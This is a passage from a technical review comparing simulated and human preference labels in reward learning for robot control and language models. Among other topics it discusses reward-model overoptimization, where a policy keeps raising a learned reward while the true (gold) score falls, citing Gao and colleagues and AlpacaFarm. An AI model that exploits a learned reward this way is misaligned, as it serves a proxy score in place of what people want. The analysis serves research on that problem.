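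The annotators also respond differently to hard questions. Bıyık and colleagues' simulated users often answer close comparisons wrongly, whereas the B-Pref annotator in this test calls a close pair a tie and answers every other pair correctly. A close query therefore does the learner little harm, so choosing easy queries helps less.

Some of the extra ties may result from the higher returns rather than from a drawback of the method. B-Pref's tie threshold grows with the agent's average return, so the method with the better agent would get more ties even if two methods chose the same pairs.

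A more recent comparison, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained neural reward models on 60 queries per task. It drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so its annotators do make errors on close pairs. It tested information gain, disagreement and entropy with five ways of representing uncertainty about a network's parameters. Only information gain matched or beat random questions with all five. This fits the idea that subtracting the annotator's uncertainty matters more when the annotator gets hard questions wrong, though the tasks and the number of queries also differed from B-Pref's.

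### Judging a method under its own assumption

The 2019 simulations use the same formula to generate answers, interpret them and select questions. Information gain avoids close pairs because the formula predicts errors on them, and the simulated users make those errors because they follow the formula. The lower number of wrong answers is therefore partly a result of the experiment's design. Volume removal also uses the correct formula to interpret answers, but it does not use the link between close pairs and errors to choose questions.

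The objection matters most if people's errors follow a different pattern. Suppose the annotator's only errors are random flips, at a rate of 10 per cent. A pair with a gap of 0.1 either way would provide 0.53 bits to a learner with the right model, as much as a pair with a large gap. A program that assumes logistic errors with a coefficient of 1 would calculate only 0.002 bits for this pair and not ask about it. A program that assumes a coefficient of 30 would make the opposite mistake with an annotator whose coefficient is 1. It would calculate 0.72 bits for the pair when the answer provides only 0.002, so it would waste the question and give the answer far too much weight.

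Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only as well as its model of the person. Their test with unknown tie parameters varied one number in the model's formula but kept the same functional form.

The test by Wilde and colleagues separates the two roles more clearly. Their learner assumes a fixed error probability, although the simulated user makes logistic errors. The competing learner uses information gain with the same logistic formula as the simulated user, so circularity should favour it.

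The learner with the wrong formula chooses questions by regret, meaning how badly one person's best path would serve another. It takes pairs of candidate weight lists, finds the best path for each, and calculates each path's cost to a person with the other weights. It then asks about the pair with the largest combined cost ratio, favoring candidates that fit the earlier answers. It does not need to distinguish between weight lists that lead to the same path.

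Wilde and colleagues ran each method 200 times with ten queries per run. The regret learner found better paths only on the two tasks with more features. On the extended driving task, the median path from information gain was still about 5 per cent worse than the best one after ten queries, while the regret learner's median path was almost as good as the best one after eight. On a navigation task, the regret learner found the best path in nearly every run after five queries. Information gain was less consistent, and its average error was still about 15 per cent after eight queries.

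Using the same error formula as the annotator therefore did not guarantee the learner an advantage. The two learners chose from different lists of paths in the driving tasks, but Wilde and colleagues report that running information gain on a list of optimal paths did not change its results. To isolate the effect of the error formula, an experimenter would also have to keep the selection rule fixed.

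The result also depends on how the experimenter measures success. On the original driving task, information gain recovered the weights more accurately, but its final paths were no better. When Wilde and colleagues moved the other car to new starting positions, path error predicted performance much better (correlation 0.92) than weight error did (0.28). On the navigation task, neither measure predicted performance on new routes.

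Park and Collins also tested a milder mismatch, in which the annotator has Gaussian noise but the learner models choices as logistic. Each of their queries requires the user of the assistive robot to try a new setting and compare it with the previous one. The program can choose the setting but has to predict its effects on the user, so a comparison that looks informative in advance may never take place.

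Park and Collins use a selection rule that looks one step ahead. For each setting, it simulates the result, updates the predictions of both the effects and the user's preferences, and calculates how much uncertainty would remain about other close comparisons. With 30 simulated users, this rule learned the reward more efficiently than methods that only maximised information gain for the predicted effects. Park and Collins present the simulations as a step before tests with real users.

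### Checks with real answers

Merker and colleagues followed their simulations with a test on people. Their program starts from demonstrations in which the demonstrator may have neglected some features. It keeps what it learned about the other features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, so it asks about clips that differ in the neglected features, because most of its uncertainty is about those features.

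In simulation, this corrected starting estimate recovered 13 per cent more reward than the standard one after five queries and 11 per cent more after ten. The largest advantage in any single test was 31 per cent. The study with 12 people also found a significant improvement after ten queries, so the benefit did not depend on simulated answers.

The study partly avoids the circularity problem while keeping a known reward function. Merker and colleagues told participants the four goals of the task and showed them three good examples. Real people then answered the questions, with any mistakes they made, and the team scored the learned reward against the one that had produced the examples. But the study chose every group of questions by information gain, so it tests the starting estimate and the explanations, not the selection rule. The program also received the correct list of neglected features,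 whereas in simulation it sometimes misidentified them and so began with a worse estimate.

In a test on human labels in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, none of the five methods predicted crowd workers' answers well. The paper attributes this to differences between the workers, because its method is designed to learn one person's preferences. Even with simulated labels, better reward learning did not clearly improve behaviour, since all the active methods produced policies of similar quality.

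Other recent work changes the annotator model or the source of the answers. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) builds the reliability of the answer into its choice model and constructs new queries that are neither too similar nor too different. Its tests cover real-world preferences, synthetic data and a simulated mobile robot. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also uses synthetic data and real-world preference datasets, but to choose which language model answers people should compare. When a dataset contains recorded human choices, the learner's formula cannot influence them, which removes the circularity. However, the learner can then choose only from pairs that people have already compared, so it cannot test the questions it would have constructed itself.

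## How simulated labels compare with human labels in control tasks

Recorded human answers can also test the simulated annotator. When people and the formula judge the same pairs of clips, the label match is the share of queries on which they give the same answer. Researchers may care more about the agent match, which is whether an agent trained on simulated labels behaves as well as one trained on human labels. Most papers that use simulated annotators compare methods, so they depend mainly on the ranking match, which means that a method that beats another with simulated labels should also beat it with human labels.

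A match in labels, in agent performance or in the ranking of methods doesn't guarantee a match in the other two. If people and the formula disagree on a quarter of all pairs, but only where the clips are almost equally good, the learned rewards may be nearly the same. If they disagree on only 2 per cent of pairs, but those are the pairs that contain a crash, the agents may drive very differently. If human labels lower every method's score by ten points, the agents perform differently but the ranking of methods stays the same. In the grid-game study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people trained on partial return followed its formula more closely, but their answers led to worse driving.

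*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison for simulated robots. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) and *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) propose new learning methods and also report training on both human and simulated labels. The table lists what each of these studies compared and includes the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

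| Study | Who labelled | Labels | Agents | Ranking of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | mostly contractors | no | yes | no |
| Metcalf and colleagues | crowd workers | yes | yes | no, one method only |
| Kim and colleagues | the authors | yes | yes | yes, three reward models |
| An and colleagues | authors of the two 2023 papers | no | yes | yes, three methods |

All four studies used an error-free simulated annotator, so none of them tested whether the random choices, flips, ties and skips of the B-Pref benchmark would bring simulated labels closer to human ones.

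### A crowd against an error-free annotator

Metcalf and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run in tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They used a version of PEBBLE whose reward model also learns how the robot moves over time. It received ten rounds of labels, the first after 10,000 training steps and the last after 190,000, then trained until step 500,000 without more labels.

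In each round, the program chose 200 pairs of clips on which its reward models disagreed, and 50 people judged every pair. They read a description of the task and could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, but if that answer was "cannot tell", the program discarded the pair. It then trained on 100 of the remaining pairs. Over the whole study, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

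The simulated annotator used the task's own reward and could declare a tie only if both clips had exactly the same sum.

The majority answer of 50 people is much more reliable than one person's answer. If each person picked the better of two clips 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, more than half of the 50 would pick it about 90 per cent of the time. Training runs usually rely on one answer per pair, and one person would probably match the formula less often than the majority did.

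### The first round

The human and simulated labels cover identical clips only in the first round. The robot had explored without any information about the task, so people judged the same 200 pairs three times, once each for standing, walking and running. Metcalf and colleagues removed 27 pairs that people could not judge, fitted one reward model to the crowd's labels and another to the simulated ones, and trained an agent on each model for 20,000 steps.

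The reported normalised return averages the ratio over training instead of comparing only the finished agents, so faster learning raises it.

| Task | Labels that match | Normalised return, human labels | Normalised return, simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Human labels led to better agents than simulated labels did on all three tasks, although on 25 to 42 per cent of pairs they contradicted the reward used to score those agents. Human and simulated labels matched least often on running, where the agents also differed least in performance. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labels need not match closely for agents to perform alike. But running is also the hardest task, and after so little training even an agent that learns from the true reward has probably not learned to run. Both ratios may be near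 1 only because none of the agents had learned much yet.

The label match also combines two kinds of disagreement. In this round the simulated annotator never declared a tie, so every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch. If a fifth of the crowd's labels for running were ties, the match could not exceed 80 per cent, and only 22 of the 42 percentage points of mismatch would be reversals, where people preferred the clip with the lower score. Separate figures for ties and reversals would show more clearly how the formula goes wrong, because a tie threshold can imitate ties but not consistent reversals.

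### Why human labels helped early

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties and weak preferences. They measured how divided the 50 votes were on a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}-1}\left(\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert u \rVert} - 1\right).$$

Here $x$ is the share of votes for each clip, $u$ is an even split, and the bars denote Euclidean length. (The paper prints the constant as $\sqrt 2 - 1$, but the scale reaches 1 only with its reciprocal.) For most pairs, the crowd's score was below 0.4, which means the vote was closer to even than 80 to 20. A "weak" preference on this scale can therefore still have a large majority behind it.

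At this stage, many clips show a robot moving almost at random, and labeling them as ties keeps the reward model from learning to distinguish them by irrelevant details. This may also explain why PEBBLE achieves higher returns with the B-Pref annotator that declares ties.

People may also have considered what was likely to happen after a clip ended. A robot that has got one leg under its body, for example, earns little reward in that clip but is close to standing up. Knox and colleagues found in their delivery game that people consider where a clip ends, which a sum of rewards leaves out. Judging clips this way would make human labels more useful early on, even without any ties.

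Metcalf and colleagues' experiment can't separate these explanations, because they didn't test a simulated annotator that declares ties or makes mistakes. A direct test would be to replace the simulated labels with ties wherever the crowd declared one, then train again. If ties were the reason, the new agent should perform as well as the one trained on human labels.

### Why they fell behind later

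Over the next nine rounds the early advantage disappeared, and after the last round the simulated labels pulled ahead.

| Task | Human, to step 190,000 | Simulated, to step 190,000 | Human, after step 190,000 | Simulated, after step 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Until step 190,000, the results with simulated and human labels differed by at most 0.02. The agents then trained for another 310,000 steps on a fixed reward model. With simulated labels, the standing robot eventually performed almost as well as with the true reward, while with human labels it hardly improved. The gap was 0.35 for standing, 0.11 for walking and 0.07 for running. The reported variation in this phase is at most 0.05, but it doesn't include the difference that another crowd would make, because the ten runs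 with human labels used different samples of 100 pairs from the same pool of crowd answers.

According to Metcalf and colleagues, people could no longer steer the agent once its behaviour came close to the goal, and the reward model trained on their answers did not generalise well to the better behaviour that followed. This is plausible because two standing robots, one slightly straighter than the other, differ in summed reward but may look the same on video.

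The votes complicate this explanation. To measure how far people agreed with each other, Metcalf and colleagues used Fleiss' κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}.$$

$P_{\text{observed}}$ is the probability that two people who judged the same pair gave the same answer, and $P_{\text{chance}}$ is what that probability would be if people answered without looking at the clips. Across all tasks, κ rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If people used the four possible answers equally often, two people would have agreed 33 per cent of the time in the first round and 59 per cent in the last.

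People thus agreed with each other more as their labels became less useful. The paper describes late labelling in one place as harder for people, based on the agents' returns, and in another as easier, based on the votes, which increasingly favoured one clip.

The label match is also inconclusive. For walking, it fell in the last two rounds, about when the agents began to diverge, which fits the idea that people were losing the ability to guide the robot. But for standing, where the agents differed most, it rose slightly near the end.

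Perhaps the crowd came to share a standard that differs from the task's reward. The same reward produced the simulated labels and scored the agents, so any difference between what people wanted and what the reward measures counts against the human labels. In an example clip of walking learned from the crowd, the robot has both feet off the ground, which is technically a run. The return doesn't show this because the walking reward depends on posture and forward speed. Metcalf and colleagues scored the finished agents only with the task's reward, though they could have had a new group of people compare them.

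The clips also differed by then, because after the first round each set of labels shaped its own agent, which produced the clips for the next round. A slightly worse reward model leads to slightly worse clips to compare, so small early differences between the labels could have grown without any change in how well people judged.

### Choosing the pairs people agree on

If disagreement between people were mostly error, training on the pairs with the clearest votes should help. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the first-round labels by training separately on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, and the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement.

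| Pairs used for training | Normalised return, standing | Normalised return, walking | Normalised return, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the clearest votes | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the most divided votes | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The clearest pairs did worse than random ones on standing and walking. They did slightly better on running, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Because there were 173 usable pairs, the highest and lowest groups shared 27 of them, so the two groups were less distinct than "highest" and "lowest" imply.

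Selecting for agreement removes most of the ties and close calls, so the remaining labels resemble those of an error-free annotator, with a clear winner in every pair. On the standing task, these labels gave a score of 0.55, almost the same as the 0.54 from simulated labels. This fits the idea that ties made the human labels useful, though the selected pairs may also have covered a narrower range of behaviour.

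B-Pref's tie-declaring annotator could have tested the idea, but it would probably have declared ties at the wrong time. Its threshold grows with the agent's return, so once the robot stands well, most clips' scores differ by less than a tenth of the average, which counts as a tie. The crowd declared ties on standing less and less often over the ten rounds. For walking and running, ties became less common and then more common again, and in the last round they were about as common as clear preferences. No single threshold rule based on the agent's return would produce both patterns.

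### Criteria that the reward leaves out

Kim and colleagues compared human labels with those that the error-free annotator computes from a formula. The authors labeled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips from a fixed dataset, and the error-free annotator labeled the same tasks. The agent then learned from the dataset, without collecting new experience, using the rewards that the reward model predicted. Kim and colleagues charted the agreement rates and described disagreement as "quite high across all tasks".

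The main example comes from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The person chose based on which way the robot was heading, but the formula had no term for direction and gave the opposite label. In a second pair, the formula's label favored a robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped over. In a third, from a task with a two-legged walker, the formula did not account for a fall.

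The first case resembles the delivery vans, where position and reward during the clip are poor indicators of where the van is going. A formula based on regret, or one that adds the expected future return, could account for direction and for a robot that can't get up again, so part of the disagreement may come from the scoring rule rather than the hidden reward.

Another part of the disagreement comes from the instructions. Kim and colleagues told the labellers to rank an ant lower if it had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was nearer. An unsteady landing counted for more than distance for the one-legged Hopper, as did slipping or walking on one leg for the two-legged walker. Because the reward function doesn't contain these criteria, the labellers would have disagreed with it even if they had made no mistakes.

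An and colleagues created a similar difference between the reward and the labelling instructions in a kitchen task. Turning on a burner earns the robot nothing because it isn't one of the four assigned chores. Two clips with the same number of completed chores therefore have equal summed rewards, but the guidelines told labellers to prefer the clip in which the robot did fewer pointless things. This rule is easy to add to a simulated annotator once someone has written it down. Low agreement between simulated and human labels in such a study means that this reward is a poor substitute for these instructions. It doesn't show that people are noisy, and adding random error to the simulated annotator would lower the agreement further.

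It is also unclear which reward the formula used in AntMaze. Kim and colleagues describe the task's reward as zero until the robot is close to the goal, which would make most pairs of short clips tie. Yet their simulated annotator preferred the clip with the robot nearer the goal, so it apparently used some measure of distance.

### Agents trained on human labels in 2017

Christiano and colleagues found that neither human nor simulated labels were consistently better. In most Atari games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. Those trained on human labels often performed like agents given 40 per cent fewer simulated labels. Possible reasons for the shortfall include labelling mistakes, differences between contractors who worked on the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling.

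In the racing game Enduro, random exploration rarely leads the agent to overtake another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. People gave credit for getting closer to overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained on the game's own score. For the four-legged Ant, the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stays upright, and human labels again led to better performance. The hidden reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. In the platform game Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels failed to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

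Metcalf and colleagues describe this evidence as task-dependent and point out that it doesn't show what makes a task suitable. Their own results from early and late rounds suggest part of an answer. In Enduro and in the first round of the walking tasks, the agent was still far from the goal, and people recognised partial progress that the summed reward left out or undervalued. Once the agent is competent, the remaining differences are often too small for people to see, but a formula can still measure them exactly.

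### Whether methods keep their ranking

Kim and colleagues trained three reward models on both kinds of label. The simplest is an ordinary network that scores each step separately. The second has a memory of earlier steps. Their own model, Preference Transformer, also uses earlier steps and learns how much weight each step should have in the total. Each row of the table averages results over four datasets, with eight runs per dataset. For the maze and locomotion tasks, 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 is that of an expert. Scores for the robot arm are success rates in per cent.

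| Tasks and labels | Step by step | With memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, simulated | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Maze, human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Locomotion, simulated | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Locomotion, human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm, simulated | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm, human | 73 | 69 | 75 |

Simulated and human labels give the same ranking for the maze and the robot arm. For locomotion, the model with memory ranks first with simulated labels, while Preference Transformer ranks first with human labels. This reversal depends on one of the four datasets, a mixture of expert and mediocre Hopper runs. On that dataset, Preference Transformer scored 39 with simulated labels and 69 with human labels, with standard deviations between runs of around 30. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer would rank first with both kinds of label.

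The size of the advantage changed more clearly than the order of the methods. On the locomotion tasks, Preference Transformer showed no benefit over the simplest network with simulated labels, but scored 21 points higher with human labels. The error-free simulated annotator adds up rewards that each depend on a single step, as the simplest network assumes. People who watch for falls and clumsy landings judge the clip as a whole, so a model that can represent this can benefit. The comparison may favor Preference Transformer because its designers wrote the labeling instructions and provided the human labels.

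Averages also hide large differences in the maze, so they are weak evidence that agents trained on simulated and human labels perform equally well. Preference Transformer's overall score barely differed between the two sources, but on one dataset for the large maze it scored 23 with simulated labels and 42 with human labels, while on the other it scored 45 with simulated labels and 20 with human labels.

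An and colleagues left AntMaze out of their own tests because of a bug. The recorded data have a new goal in every episode, but the software always uses the same one. When they fixed this, the scores of a standard algorithm that learns from the true reward fell from between 55 and 66 to between 1.5 and 14.5. The human labels may also be affected, because a robot that seemed to be walking away from the goal could have been heading for a different one.

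An and colleagues compared three methods on locomotion, a robot hand that turns a pen, and the kitchen task. Two use Preference Transformer's reward model and differ only in whether CQL or IQL then trains the policy. The third, their own DPPO, has no reward model and trains the policy directly to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones.

| Tasks, human labels | With CQL | With IQL | DPPO |
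|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 62 | 68 | 79 |
| Pen | 25 | 48 | 76 |
| Kitchen | 13 | 44 | 51 |

DPPO was still the best on average with simulated labels. DPPO and the IQL version performed about as well as they had with human labels, but the CQL version did considerably worse. The CQL version was already last in every group, so its lower scores widened the gaps without changing the overall order. An and colleagues conclude that simulated and human labels shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

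Both versions learn their rewards the same way, so the choice of policy algorithm alone can determine how much the source of the labels matters. An experimenter who checks a reward model against human labels with one algorithm can't assume the result holds for another.

Across the two papers, the ranking of methods by average differs between simulated and human labels only once, and that difference depends on a single dataset. However, each paper compares only three methods, and all the simulated annotators were error-free. The comparisons therefore don't show whether methods designed to cope with wrong labels, such as RIME, would rank the same under simulated label flips as under human errors.

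### One formula and many people

The learners in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* poorly fitted crowd-sourced labels of the kind that Yuan, Hao and colleagues collected for the Uni-RLHF benchmark. The paper attributes this to the crowd having many hidden rewards, whereas a simulated annotator usually has one.

Random error would also produce a poor fit. The measure of fit was the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual answer, and random error limits how high it can go. If an annotator errs 5 per cent of the time, even a perfect model can't do better than −0.20 on average. At a 30 per cent error rate, the limit is −0.61, close to the −0.69 of a coin toss. Roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the simulated labels in the same paper were wrong, so they were easier to predict with any method.

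An experimenter would have to ask the same person the same question twice to tell disagreement from inconsistency. Metcalf and colleagues' platform didn't allow this, so their low first-round κ has the same ambiguity. The annotators may have had different ideas of what a good first attempt at walking looks like, or they may have been guessing.

*Decomposition and Foresight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly compared human and simulated teachers in a study with 18 users. It examined both the patterns in people's choices (label match) and the behaviour of the resulting agents (agent match). The study was between-subjects, with different people in different conditions. With only 18 people, two or three unusual users in one condition can noticeably shift its average, so such a study is better for learning how people choose than for estimating how often they agree with a formula.

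### What the formulas leave out

B-Pref's annotator can be random, forgetful, careless or undecided, but these tendencies stay fixed during training, apart from thresholds that change with the agent's return. Lee and colleagues included no settings for fatigue, drift, delay or misunderstanding.

Fatigue makes errors more common as a session goes on. Suppose the flip rate rises steadily from 5 to 20 per cent over 1,000 queries. A benchmark might apply the average rate of 12.5 per cent to every query, but a tired annotator makes most of the mistakes on the later clips, which show the agent at its best and require the finest distinctions. The crowd workers in the walking study could stop whenever they liked and gave 138 answers on average, though one person gave 1,897. The late decline in that study may therefore not be due to fatigue, whereas a single person who labels an entire run cannot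 stop when tired.

Drift is a change in what the person wants. Someone might at first be pleased with any car that stays on the road, and later start to care about speed. In the running example, a passenger whose weights change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) prefers clip B at first and clip A afterwards. Each answer reflects what the passenger wanted at the time, but a learner that keeps all its labels in one database treats one of them as an error, and a filter like RIME's might reverse the newer one because it contradicts the reward model. The tie threshold in B-Pref also changes over time, but this never reverses a preference.

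Delay matters because the agent can keep learning while people answer. A formula produces labels immediately, so they always concern the current behaviour. If a crowd takes a day to return its answers, the program can either pause or keep training with an outdated reward model. If it keeps training, the agent may no longer produce clips like the ones being labelled. A simulation could reproduce this by holding back each batch of labels for a fixed number of training steps.

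Annotators who misunderstand a task make consistent errors. Someone who reads "walk" as "move forward as fast as possible" gives clear, repeatable answers to the wrong question. No flip rate imitates this, because the mistakes all favor the same wrong behavior and collecting more labels reinforces them. The nearest equivalent is to give some of the simulated annotators a second hidden reward that represents the misreading. Human studies often remove people who misunderstand the task before the analysis. Knox and colleagues dropped participants who did poorly on questions about the game, so the formulas they tested describe people who had understood it.

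## Simulated annotators for language-model answers

Robot benchmarks come with a reward function, but there is no formula for how well a paragraph explains the causes of the Great Depression. A list of features such as length would miss most of what readers care about. To simulate someone who compares answers, an experimenter therefore has to learn the hidden reward from people first. Experimenters usually train a large reward model on human comparisons, freeze it, and use it to label new queries. Each query contains two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips.

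### From a sentiment classifier to a large reward model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used an early hidden reward for text, the log-odds from a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. A language model continued excerpts from books, and a simulated annotator always picked the highest-scoring of four continuations. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these labels, the language model scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier. People preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to those from a classifier-trained model 77 per cent of the time. The classifier was good enough to test the algorithm, but because it was trained on product reviews, it poorly predicted what people consider a positive continuation of a story.

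More recent simulators use a reward model that already imitates people's choices between answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) simulates each choice in four steps.

1. The learner, a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters, writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback gives each answer a score.
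3. The program puts the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula to get the first answer's chance of winning.
4. It draws a choice at random with that probability.

The formula has no separate rationality coefficient, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. In control tasks, a coefficient of 1 means little because the units of reward are arbitrary. For language-model answers, human preferences can set the units. If 73 per cent of labellers preferred one answer and the reward model was fitted with the usual cross-entropy loss, it should learn a reward gap of about 1 between the two answers, and the simulated annotator will prefer the same answer 73 per cent of the time. That percentage reflects both labellers' mistakes and their real differences of opinion.

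Asghari and colleagues made the simulator much larger than the learner so that its choices would be more complex than the learner's behaviour. Human choices may also be more complex than the learner's behaviour, so they expect their results to be more likely to carry over to people. If the learner's reward model had the same size and design as the simulator, it might copy the hidden reward almost perfectly, which would make learning look too easy. However, the learner still interprets the labels with the same Bradley–Terry formula that generated them.

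The simulator also grades the finished models by comparing their answers to 1,000 new prompts with those of the original Gemma model. By this measure, a learner that chose its own queries needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a standard method with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate this to a thousandfold reduction at a million choices. They report no training run with human labels, so these figures apply to an annotator with one fixed reward and purely logistic errors.

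### What a gold model made measurable

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a learned hidden reward to study overoptimization, which is expensive to measure with human labels. Their "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always picking the one with the higher score. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Drawing the labels at random had given noisier results.

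They then optimised a language model against a learned reward model and scored its answers with both that model and the gold model. The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. Tracking the gold score with human annotators would take a large new batch of labels at every point.

One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest learned score. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then follows

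$$\text{gain in gold score} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers are from the model's usual ones, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, where $d$ is 2.4, and then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where $d$ is 3.2.

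Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. Simple random error in the learned reward would not explain the fall. If the learned score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking the answer with the highest learned score would gain less than expected but would not make the answers worse.

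*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats the gold model as the truth, so it can't measure how well that model's scores match what people want. Labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to do what they asked for, and a gold model trained on their choices can learn the same mistake. Gao and colleagues also warn that the gold model and the learned ones may be too similar to represent the difference between a person and a reward model. Using a much larger gold model reduces this similarity, but it may still share training data with the learned models and make some of the same errors.

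Over-optimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences. It fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and compared error-free labels with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6 per cent of 300,000 pairs. The formula gives this error rate at a reward gap of about 0.7, so the two answers in many pairs must have had similar rewards, as expected when the same model writes both.

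With error-free labels, the learner's highest gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. This curve explained 99 per cent of the variation for the smallest learner. With random labels it still explained 95 per cent, but a plain logarithm fitted just as well, so the exact form of the trend was harder to identify. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

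### Why AlpacaFarm flips a quarter of its labels

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates annotators without a numerical reward by asking language models which of two answers is better. It uses 13 combinations of model and prompt to imitate a varied group of people. When the labels are for training, it also flips each one with a probability of 25 per cent.

The flips were needed to reproduce the results seen with human labels. As optimisation continued, models trained on human preferences improved and then got worse, while models trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt kept improving. The single-prompt labels also made best-of-1,024 sampling look much better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, although PPO did better with human labels.

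The table compares the sources of labels. Inconsistency is the average rate at which one label differs from the majority of three others from the same source. The last column shows how often people preferred the PPO-trained model's answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Source of labels | Inconsistency | Over-optimisation | Human win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | yes | 55% |
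| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | no | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators | 0.26 | no | not tested |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flipped | 0.43 | yes | 43% |

Flipping labels mattered more for over-optimisation than varying the annotators. Over-optimisation also seemed to appear when Dubois and colleagues flipped the labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, but not when they used all 13 annotators without flips. They tested flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 per cent and chose 25 because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. The rate is therefore not an estimate of how often people make mistakes, and the resulting annotator is less consistent than people.

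Over-optimisation can also occur without wrong labels, as Gao and colleagues found in 2022 using error-free ones. AlpacaFarm's reward models had 7 billion parameters, more than any learned reward model in that study, and larger reward models over-optimise less. So even without flipped labels, the decline might have appeared in AlpacaFarm with more optimisation.

The annotator that best reproduced over-optimisation also produced the worst model. PPO with flipped labels didn't improve on the 44 per cent human win rate that the language model had before any preference training. AlpacaFarm aims to match the ranking of methods, rather than the labels or the agents.

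Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between results in simulation and with people. The models compared include four ready-made ones, such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT, for which only the evaluation differed between the two settings. Without them, the correlation across the remaining six models is 0.94. Two of these six learned only from example answers, without preference labels.

The evidence that rankings carry over from simulated to human labels comes from four preference-learning methods, which ranked in the same order with both. In simulation, the gap between the top two was within the margin of error. The team also left two methods out of the human tests because they had performed poorly during development, so the study could not have found a method that works with people but fails in simulation.

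### How much people disagree about text

A simulated annotator needs some inconsistency because people disagree a lot about written answers. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts for their 2019 study, two of them agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They agreed with hired labellers only 38 per cent of the time on sentiment and 46 per cent on summaries. The researchers note that even people who understand the task in the same way and try to be consistent often disagree, especially on similar texts.

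We can convert the 60 per cent agreement into an error rate. Suppose everyone picks the best text with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two people then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2/3$, which is 0.6 when $p$ is 0.76. But agreement would also be 60 per cent if nobody made mistakes and 76 per cent of people liked that text best, with the rest divided equally among the other three.

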